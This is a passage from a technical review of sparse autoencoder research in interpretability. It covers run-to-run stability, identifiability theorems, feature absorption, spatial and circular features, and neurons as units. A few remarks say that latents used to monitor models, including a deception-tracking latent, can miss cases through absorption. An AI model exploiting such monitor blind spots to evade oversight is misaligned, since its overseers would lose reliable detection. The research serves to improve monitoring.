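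Results differ on which sparsity rule is the most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent on Pythia-160M, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and an ℓ1 penalty on GPT-2. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also used GPT-2, with 16,384 latents, and compared the decoder atoms of repeated runs at a threshold of 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent.

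| Sparsity rule | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with ℓ1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

At a similar number of active latents, ReLU is much more stable than TopK but reconstructs less. When both explain about 86 per cent of the variance, ReLU is still more stable but uses almost three times as many latents. The opposite result on Pythia may come from rare latents. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU autoencoder had a large group of rarely active latents with low cosines, which pull down an average over the whole dictionary. A stricter threshold lowers the stable fraction for every rule, but it did not change their order in the GPT-2 comparison.

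### Unstable latents and the subspaces they share

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders for their main experiment, enough to estimate how often each latent reappears across runs. Most latents were either stable or unstable, with relatively few in between.

The unstable latents also mattered less. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents tended to mention spelling and punctuation, and the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

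Unstable atoms rarely reappear individually in another run, but the space they span does. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run accounted for the unstable atoms in another run nearly as well as for those in the first. The runs may therefore be finding the same region of activation space and dividing it up differently.

This can happen in a synthetic example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, eight active at a time, where 20 of the features lie in a single plane. The spark is therefore at most 3, which is too small for the uniqueness theorems to guarantee unique codes. The other 80 features came back in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

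On GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable atoms occupy about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768, compared with 80 per cent for the stable atoms. Reproducing such a large subspace is a much weaker result than reproducing the atoms in it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the example shows one possible mechanism and doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

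More training data reduces the instability without removing it. In the same GPT-2 setting, the unstable fraction fell early in training and then levelled off near 8 per cent at 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so an autoencoder can reconstruct well long before its dictionary settles. Because these percentages compare small runs with a large one, they can't be set directly against results from tests that change only the seed. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but the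 proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it.

### A theorem about approximate agreement

A uniqueness theorem is more useful if its conditions concern the trained autoencoders themselves. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove one for two autoencoders that both satisfy the following conditions:

- They reconstruct every activation with an error of length at most ε.
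- The atoms in any two supports that occur in the data, taken together, have the restricted isometry property with some δ below 1.
- For each atom, some two supports have that atom and no other in common, and any two atoms appear in separate supports that don't overlap.
- The coefficients on each support vary in all k directions, and are the best ones for the chosen atoms.

If the activations are also bounded and ε is small enough, the two dictionaries and their codes approximately agree up to order and sign, and the differences shrink to zero as ε does. Like the older proofs, this one first matches subspaces, then individual atoms.

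The second condition is the new one. The ordinary restricted isometry property must hold for every set of 2k atoms, and with 4,096 latents and k = 40 there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ such sets. The approximate version covers only combinations of supports that occur, which one can sample. For a set of atoms S, Nelson and colleagues compute

(1/|S|) × the sum of cos²(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all ordered pairs of different atoms in S,

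which is zero if the atoms are perpendicular. Instead of testing every pair of inputs, they take the 2k latents with the largest encoder outputs on a single input, since those atoms are likely to overlap the most. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected value is about 0.10. TopK atoms on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, and adding the measure to the training loss as a penalty brought a related design down to 0.11.

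This check is informative but can't confirm the condition, because the theorem depends on the worst set of atoms and the check measures an average. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.9 add only 0.02 to the score of a set of 80, yet they make δ at least 0.9. The limit on the error is an even bigger obstacle to applying the theorem. With k = 40 and inputs of unit length, the formula in the proof limits ε to at most about 0.007 in the most favourable case, whereas the Pythia autoencoders had typical errors of about 0.4. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee agreement for these models, although it explains what would produce it.

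(After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues translated the main argument into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. The condition listed above is the corrected one.)

They tested three changes, adding them one after another. The first allows negative coefficients, so a direction and its opposite no longer need separate atoms. The second adds the penalty, and the third replaces the single-pass encoder with a learned encoder that refines the code in five steps. The last column converts their overlap score into the approximate number of active latents, out of 40, that two runs share on the same input.

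| Autoencoder | Atom agreement, synthetic | Atom agreement, Pythia | Active latents in common, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.81 | 23 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 31 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.86 | 28 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.80 | 22 |

Dictionaries from two training runs can thus have an average atom cosine of 0.81 while their codes differ in almost half of their active latents. Someone who relies on a latent to monitor a model needs both the dictionaries and the codes to agree across runs.

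All of the improvement on Pythia came from negative coefficients. The penalty slightly reduced agreement between runs on Pythia, but it made codes more consistent on an image-recognition network. The five-step encoder was nearly perfect on synthetic data but the least consistent on Pythia, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, since an encoder that can find better codes may also be harder to train to the same solution twice.

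### Solving for every code again

The alternative is to give up the trained encoder, as in the alternating method that Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested. Its results got worse with many features, perhaps for lack of data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) made five passes over a million observations with a similar method. For each input, they find a non-negative code with FISTA, then refit the non-zero coefficients without the L1 penalty to undo the shrinkage it causes. They hold these codes fixed while they update the dictionary. An extra penalty makes very similar atoms less likely to be active on the same input.

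Their synthetic data had 768 dimensions and between 3,072 and 12,288 features, with about 60 active at a time. The method recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings. When all features were equally common, the average cosine between TopK's atoms and the true ones fell from 0.98 for the smallest dictionary to 0.18 for the largest. The largest dictionary has a compressed-sensing threshold of about 640 dimensions, below the 768 available, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain TopK's failure. Each feature in the largest dictionary appeared about 4,900 times in the data, compared with about five times in the largest test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Per-input sparse coding can therefore work with many features, although the refitting and the extra penalty may have helped as much as the additional data.

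Choi and colleagues report that, on activations from two vision and two language networks, agreement between seeds was 17.6 per cent higher for dictionaries and 35.9 per cent higher for codes than the average across six kinds of autoencoder. The gain over the best of the six will be smaller. The larger improvement in the codes fits the idea that a single encoder pass is one source of the disagreement between seeds.

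### How every run can be wrong in the same way

Principal component analysis returns the same components every time, provided that their variances differ, so its MCC on photographs would be perfect even though it would find none of the edges. A sparse autoencoder can also have a consistent bias. For example, an L1 penalty could lead every well-trained run to merge "elephant" with "animal" in the same atom. Song and colleagues accept that a dictionary must still be tested for faithfulness to the model, however consistent it is.

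Autoencoders can learn similar features because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection was initialized with the same random seed. They suspect that an earlier study's success in matching features between neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights to see how much agreement the procedure produces by itself. The stable fraction fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. The agreement on the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend on something the language model learned, which is good evidence that stable latents are not purely a product of the autoencoder. But a consistent mixture of two learned features would also pass this control.

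Choi and colleagues give more direct support for using agreement as a guide to accuracy. Across their synthetic settings and methods, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary and at 0.99 with recovery of the true codes. But they drew each feature independently, so their data contain no pairs like "animal" and "elephant" that every run might merge in the same way.

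## Dependent and curved features in language and vision models

Most of the synthetic tests drew their features independently, and nearly all treated a feature as a single direction that is either on or off. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has constructed a case where every feature is a direction but no dictionary can recover all of them with the right strengths. In his example, a language model represents 1,000 animals as directions in a 50-dimensional subspace. The 50 dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal is a combination of them. Some of the model's circuits (groups of weights that do one job together) read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attributes, for instance to predict that a furry animal may bother people with allergies.

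Two attributes and one animal are enough to see the problem. Let size be (1, 0) and furriness (0, 1), and let "bear" be (0.6, 0.8). When the text mentions a bear, the activation is x = (0.6, 0.8), and the circuits read 1 along "bear", 0.6 along size and 0.8 along furriness. If we put all three directions in a dictionary and use these readings as the code, the result is

1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6),

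which is twice the activation. The codes that do reproduce x have the form (t, 0.6(1 − t), 0.8(1 − t)), so the reading for "bear" is right only if both attributes are zero. For t between 0 and 1 the L1 penalty is 1.4 − 0.4t, which is lowest at t = 1. Sparse coding therefore returns the bear and drops its attributes. In 50 dimensions the gap is wider, because a typical animal costs 1 as a single atom and about 5.6 as a sum of attributes.

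With a dictionary of animals, a circuit that uses size appears as 1,000 small connections, one from each animal. A dictionary of attributes makes that circuit look simple, but the circuit that stores facts about elephants then has 50 connections.

Critics of the example reply that the attributes are the real units. An elephant made only of typical elephant attributes can't be combined freely with other attributes, since making it tiny also makes it less of an elephant. If the model gave every animal a separate label direction, a dictionary of labels and attributes would work. Bushnaq answers that the animal directions are still special because circuits read them, and a description in terms of attributes hides those circuits. The disagreement is partly about whether "feature" means something that varies on its own or a quantity that the network uses. The example is hypothetical, and nobody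 has shown how common such subspaces are in real models, but it illustrates a more general worry. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features that describe the statistics of the activations rather than the features that the model computes with. Bushnaq would instead start from the weights, separate them into simple circuits, and see which directions each circuit reads.

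### Splitting and absorption

Animals and attributes are an extreme case of dependence. Hierarchies, such as "elephant" under "animal", are a milder and very common case, and they cause two oddities in sparse autoencoders.

In feature splitting, one latent of a small dictionary becomes several latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 text split into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B had one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They regard this kind of splitting as fairly harmless, since the separate latents are easy to identify and sometimes more useful than a single combined one.

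Feature absorption is worse because it is hard to notice. A latent appears to track a general concept but does not activate on some of its instances, where a more specific latent supplies the missing direction. Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a toy model with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made a single change, so that the second feature, present in 5 per cent of inputs, occurred only with the first, present in 25 per cent. The first latent still had the right atom but was active only when the second feature was absent. The second latent's atom became the sum of both features' directions.

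An L1 penalty rewards this, just as it favoured a merged atom for "animal" and "elephant". The parent is present alone in 20 per cent of inputs and with its child in 5 per cent. If all strengths are 1, the true dictionary has an average penalty of

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30,

while the dictionary with absorption has

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.27,

and both reconstruct every input perfectly. Counting active latents gives a similar result, 0.30 against 0.25 per input. A single encoder pass is enough to produce the gap in the parent's activity. An encoder row equal to the parent direction minus the child direction gives a reading of 1 when the parent is alone and 0 when both are present. Absorption can also be partial. If the parent has strength 1 and the child 0.5, the cheapest code with the merged atom leaves the parent latent active at only half its proper strength.

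Chanin and colleagues looked for this in real autoencoders using spelling, because the right answers are known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, for each letter. Layer 3 has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on the word "short", where a latent for that specific word is active instead. The atom of the "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent is active about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

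Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from that latent's atom beforehand. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed component, which a list of the latent's strongest examples would not have revealed. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or sparsity did not remove it. None of the public Gemma autoencoders matched the linear probes. The practical risk is clearest in monitoring, where a latent that tracks deception in most texts could fail to activate on the kind of deceptive text that has its own latent.

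A lower penalty explains why a well-trained autoencoder would absorb features, but training may reach the same result even without a penalty. That is the claim of a theoretical account from December 2025 by Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which covers transcoders and crosscoders as well. Like Cui and colleagues, they assume that an input almost never contains two features. The loss then splits into one term per feature and is zero exactly when

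aᵢ = Âσ(Waᵢ) for every true atom aᵢ,

where  is the learned dictionary, W the encoder and σ the rule that makes the code sparse. With more latents than features, these equations leave many solutions, and some reconstruct everything without containing a single true feature.

Training can also stop before the loss reaches zero. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, one of which is dead. The other responds equally to both features and has the atom (½, ½). Its errors on the two features are (½, −½) and (−½, ½). These cancel in the update to the atom, so the atom doesn't change. Each error is also perpendicular to the atom, so the encoder gets no update either. The latent stays polysemantic although a perfect solution exists. Tang and colleagues show that hierarchies create similar stopping points with absorption, where one latent responds to particular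 sub-concepts and another responds to the rest.

The assumption of extreme rarity fits that description better than it fits Chanin and colleagues' toy model, in which a child and its parent are separate features that are always present together. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far their results extend to moderate sparsity. Their remedy, feature anchoring, ties some learned features to directions known in advance. They report much better recovery on synthetic data and on real activations, but someone must supply those directions, which is hardest when the features are unknown and discovery matters most.

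### Patches that belong to one object

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of patches and computes an activation for each. Maps of where a latent is active often have holes inside the object the latent should cover, and neighbouring patches of one lawn or ceiling use different atoms. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* traces some of this to the training objective. An ordinary autoencoder adds up a separate penalty for every patch, so shuffling the patches of an image would leave the loss unchanged. This amounts to a prior under which the features in each patch are independent of those in the others. The title refers to this independence between patches, not to independence between atoms.

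The activations themselves are far from shuffled. In DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, a patch's true neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image, and nearby patches remained more similar than distant ones from the first layer to the last. (The same argument applies to language models, since ordinary autoencoders also treat successive tokens as unrelated.)

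The proposed remedy, Spatial-SAE, writes the code of each patch p as a sum of two sparse codes, u_p + v_p. The smooth part u holds content that a patch shares with its neighbours, and v holds local detail such as boundaries and small objects. The loss gains the term

β × [sum over neighbouring pairs of (‖u_p − u_q‖² − ‖v_p − v_q‖²) + κ × sum over patches of ‖v_p‖²].

The first difference makes neighbouring smooth codes similar. The second has a minus sign, so it makes neighbouring detail codes differ, and the κ term stops their difference from growing without limit.

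If four patches in a row show grass, a dictionary might use one grass atom with coefficients 1, 1, 1, 1, or it might alternate between two atoms with coefficients 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1. The L1 penalty is 4 either way, so if both reconstruct equally well, an ordinary autoencoder's loss is the same for both. The smoothness term is 0 for the single atom and 6β for the alternating pair, because both of the pair's coefficients change at each of the three boundaries between patches.

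The encoder follows the same division. It first estimates the smooth code of a patch from the neighbouring patches alone, then subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the patch and encodes the remainder.

The first test used synthetic images on a 16 by 16 grid, with known features that had both smooth and local structure. The features did not come from the prior behind the new loss, because drawing them from that prior would have made the test too easy. The test included 300 matched comparisons between Spatial-SAE and an ordinary autoencoder for each sparsity rule. The table gives the share that Spatial-SAE won.

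| Sparsity rule | MCC | Correct support (F1) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

Training the two-part network with the spatial term, rather than without it, raised the F1 score for the support in every setting of the sweep, but by at most 6.9 percentage points. Part of the method's total gain comes from the new encoder.

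The second test, on DINOv2, compared latents with regions that people had labelled in photographs. The score for each class, such as "painting", was the F1 of the best single latent divided by that of a linear probe. With TopK, Spatial-SAE raised the average score from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent. It also raised a measure of how similar codes are within a region, compared with equally distant patches in different regions, from 15.5 to 25.9. Both measures improved under all four sparsity rules, and a language model that was not told the maps' origin also gave Spatial-SAE's higher ratings.

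Reconstruction got worse, with the ordinary autoencoder explaining 0.11 more of the variance for slow changes across the image and 0.37 more for the finest detail. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* calls the drop modest and places it where "concepts do not live", which is true of the labelled regions but less obviously true of DINOv2. A network may well compute with edges and textures that no annotator outlined. The rise in the region measure is weak evidence, because the new loss enforces what the measure scores and the new encoder, unlike the ordinary one, receives neighbouring patches. The comparison with the linear probe is more convincing. It shows that spatial context yields latents closer to human categories, but labelled photographs can't show whether those latents are also closer to the network's own features.

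### Features that form a circle

Some concepts don't fit a single direction. According to IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and use these circles to reason about time. The days are about 51 degrees apart on their circle, so "three days after Friday" is a rotation of about 154 degrees from Friday to Monday. In this research, a feature is called irreducibly multidimensional if it can't be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

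A dictionary can only cover a circle piece by piece. With seven atoms in the plane, one for each day, it can reconstruct the days perfectly, but a list of seven latents does not include their order, which someone would have to find by comparing the atoms' angles. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as the time of day, the number of atoms becomes arbitrary. The table shows the worst case, a point midway between two atoms, for points of length 1 and evenly spaced atoms.

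| Atoms | Squared error with one atom active | L1 penalty with two active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 1.005 |

Both columns keep improving as atoms are added, so a larger dictionary will split the circle more finely. Edge detectors learned from photographs similarly sample a continuous range of positions and tilts.

Sparsity can also apply to groups of atoms rather than single atoms. Two perpendicular atoms with coefficients cos θ and sin θ reproduce every point of the circle exactly, so the pair can count as one active group. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested a method of this type, its Block-Sparse Featurizer, on artificial activations made by adding points from several known curved shapes. It recovered the shapes well, while a standard autoencoder recovered them poorly. Because the data matched the method's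 assumptions, the test shows that autoencoders can fail on curved features more than it shows that real activations contain many of them. Grouping also brings back the ambiguity of atoms that always occur together, since the data can determine the plane the atoms span but not which directions in it are the atoms.

However, a circle in a plot may come from ordinary one-dimensional features that are correlated. Suppose that a model has a separate direction for each day of the week, with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between adjacent days and 0 between all others, perhaps because adjacent days appear in similar texts. These directions span seven dimensions. Because their similarities depend only on distance around the week, the principal components are waves around the week. After the mean is subtracted, the two largest are the sine and cosine that complete one cycle per week. A plot of these two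 components places the seven days on a perfect circle, even though the example involves no rotation, and accounts for 65 per cent of the variance.

Intervening on the activations can help separate the two readings. If the circle is the unit, turning an activation by 51 degrees within the plane should move the model's answer by one day, and points between the days should also be meaningful. If the days are separate features, changing only the plane would leave the other 35 per cent of the variance pointing to the old day. The readings are harder to tell apart when a concept has only a few values. Under a strict reading of the definition, seven isolated points could count as seven parts that never occur together, so whether the days form an irreducible feature depends on how much the activations fill the gaps between them.

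### What an optimal dictionary must look like

The splits, holes and pieces might come from the network, or the method might impose them. Dorrell sets aside how the data arose and asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative codes and the best possible code for every observation.

If the dictionary is optimal, no small change to the codes can lower the loss. This implies a necessary condition for two atoms that are each sometimes inactive. Dividing each value of s₂ by its average and subtracting 1 gives a rescaled value that is −1 when the feature is inactive. Across the observations in which s₁ is zero, the range of these rescaled values must contain the negative of the cosine between the two atoms.

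The condition is easy to meet for "dog" and "indoors", because some texts without dogs are set indoors and others are not. If "indoors" has strength 1 in 5 per cent of texts, the values run from −1 to 19, so any cosine is allowed. The condition is nearly impossible to meet for "dog" and "labrador". A text without dogs never has labradors, so the only remaining value is −1 and the cosine must be 1, which means the two atoms would have to be identical. The true dictionary of a hierarchy therefore can't be optimal, whatever the angle between its atoms.

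Splitting and absorption both prevent a parent latent and its child from being active together. Splitting replaces a "dog" latent with one latent for each breed. Absorption keeps the "dog" latent but restricts it to dogs that no breed latent covers, so it becomes one more category alongside the breeds. Dorrell shows that such mutually exclusive categories are stable if each is inactive at least half the time. Finding no parent-and-child pair in a dictionary therefore gives no evidence about whether the network represents hierarchies.

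By the same reasoning, an optimal dictionary can omit a feature that varies freely while each atom is inactive. But it can't have a "dog" atom and leave "labrador" in the reconstruction error, even if the two directions are perpendicular, so the "dog" atom must include some of the labrador direction.

Dorrell also explains the pairs of latents with opposite atoms that other researchers had found in autoencoders for Gemma 2. These latents are active on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs. With non-negative codes and a weak penalty, two opposite atoms are the best way to represent a single quantity that is away from its minimum more than half the time. If the quantity is away from its minimum less often, one atom is enough. Each pair therefore probably represents one signed variable, and the pairs do disappear in autoencoders that allow negative coefficients.

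As the dictionary grows, the optimum approaches one atom for each ray, a direction from the autoencoder's bias in which data lie. The reason is the same as for absorption, since a single atom along the sum of two incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using both. With enough atoms, splitting therefore stops only when every ray has its own. A full circle centred on the bias has infinitely many rays, which agrees with the table above, and in Bushnaq's example each animal is a ray. The proof requires a number of atoms that grows with the square of the number of observations, about 500,000 for 1,000 observations, so for real dictionaries the result describes a tendency. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that a larger dictionary will be closer to a network's basic units.

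These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe ideal inference, while a real autoencoder has a limited encoder. Plascencia's autoencoders were far from the optimum. Dorrell therefore tested a public autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2. Among 3,700 latents, or about 14 million ordered pairs, he found no pair that broke the condition on English web text like the training data. Violations appeared when he applied the same autoencoder to other layers, to French and German Wikipedia, and to computer code. A latent for French loanwords, rare in English, was active throughout the French text, including every time a latent for words like "as" was active, so the two had become parent and child. Passing the test only confirms that the latents suit the objective and the data, not that they are the network's own features. Violations are more useful to an interpreter, who can count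 them on code to see whether a dictionary trained on English prose still fits before using it to monitor a model that writes code.

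## Neurons against learned dictionaries as the units of representation

Researchers began learning dictionaries for neural networks because so many individual neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that they responded to apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual reading, which is that the neuron had come to respond to two things that, as far as anyone could tell, shared no underlying feature. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues' rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 OpenAI project found good automatic descriptions for only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

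Many researchers still assume that individual neurons are hard to interpret. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a team of language-model agents to refine neuron descriptions, on the grounds that one description per neuron tends to be vague. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, attributes the difficulty of interpreting MLP neurons to superposition. But during 2026 several groups reported that neurons are easier to interpret than this assumption implies, so learning a dictionary may be unnecessary.

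### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition is only one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. A hidden layer with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but they can also occur in a layer that has no more features than neurons. Work on toy models has suggested that polysemanticity can also result from features rotated away from the neuron axes or from unlucky starting weights.

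A network may also mix quantities because its arithmetic requires it. Since

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4,

it can multiply two numbers using neurons that respond to their sum and their difference. Each of these neurons responds to both numbers, although there are only two quantities to represent. Or the observer may lack the right concept. To someone who had never heard of mammals, a neuron that responded to bats, whales and mice, but not to swallows or sharks, would look polysemantic.

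When neurons are hard to interpret, the remedy depends on the cause. Only superposition calls for an overcomplete dictionary; a rotation calls for a square one, and a missing concept calls for a better description. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. A layer never has more principal components than neurons, so at least some of the difficulty there probably came from using the wrong axes rather than from having too few dimensions.

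### Circuits built from neurons

In a transformer's MLP, a matrix maps the neurons' activations to a shorter output vector, which is added to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce (not the Arora who studied word vectors) noticed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that earlier comparisons with autoencoder latents had used the coordinates of this output vector instead of the neurons. The nonlinearity makes the axes of the hidden layer special, but nothing does the same for the output's axes. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison has a similar limitation, because the coordinates their latents outscored were mostly those of the residual stream.

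Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that are enough to perform a task. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" needs "does", not "do". They scored every unit for its influence on the choice, kept the highest-scoring units and held all the others at their average values. Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and scores the two equally when every unit is held at its average. A circuit that preserves 3.8 of those points on its own has a faithfulness of 0.95. If holding the circuit's units at their averages, instead of the others, leaves a gap of 0.2 points, the circuit's completeness is 0.05, where 0 is ideal.

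Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of latents. A better method of scoring influence, called RelP, closed the gap. The first method averaged gradients over ten steps between a singular and a plural version of each sentence. RelP treats every nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for a given sentence and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. In another task, the model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons encoded the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

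Unlike most of the evidence below, this work appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, ICML. But a small circuit isn't necessarily readable, and verb agreement is a simple task. The autoencoders were trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. The experiment therefore doesn't compare neurons with a dictionary learned from the hidden layer itself, as Bricken and colleagues' was.

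### A V shape instead of cats and cars

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, but in October 2026 he withdrew the paper's interpretation of it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he calls superposition the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and he now regards the neuron as a detector of V shapes. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The pool table is useful evidence because no one would have predicted it from "cats and cars". On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. An observer therefore can't tell from this neuron's activity alone whether a picture contains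 a cat or a car.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a neuron can also respond to very different inputs, but its features are put together because they rarely occur at the same time, whereas an offshoot has some connection to what the neuron already detects.

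In his most informative experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the retrained network. If a shortage of neurons had caused the problem, changing the architecture alone should not have removed it. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. However, he judged for himself which neurons were easy to interpret. An image classifier may also need far fewer features than a language model, so it could have room for all of them when a language model does not.

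For language models the evidence is thinner. In most current models a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream x,

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

where g and u are learned directions. SiLU(z) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large and positive, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, and so can the neuron's activation. Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, as a separate unit. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

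### Goodfire's measurements on one model

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2 (in natural-log units per token), this would lower the probability the model typically gives the correct next token by about 6 per cent. The result bears on superposition because a feature that overlaps with many others may be spread thinly across neurons. A feature of length 1 spread evenly over 100 neurons contributes only 0.1 to each, so zeroing the weak activations would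 usually remove it. Since zeroing them did little harm, they can't hold much that matters to average predictions. They could still hold many rare features, because losing a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would hardly change the average.

Next, they traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". A neuron has one mode if it responds to two kinds of text through the same circuit, and two if it takes part in two different computations. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This is a better test than reading the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, because it depends on how the network uses the neuron, not only on whether a person sees a resemblance between the texts.

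Research agents wrote a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a language model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. As in the police lineup for word senses, random alternatives are easy to reject, so a poor description of the Colorado neuron, such as "American geography", would often pass. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted token by token from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

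Tigges and colleagues limit their conclusion to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of a neuron's range of values. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of neurons concern the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines their outputs instead. An active neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its contribution can only point in that vector's direction or the opposite one.

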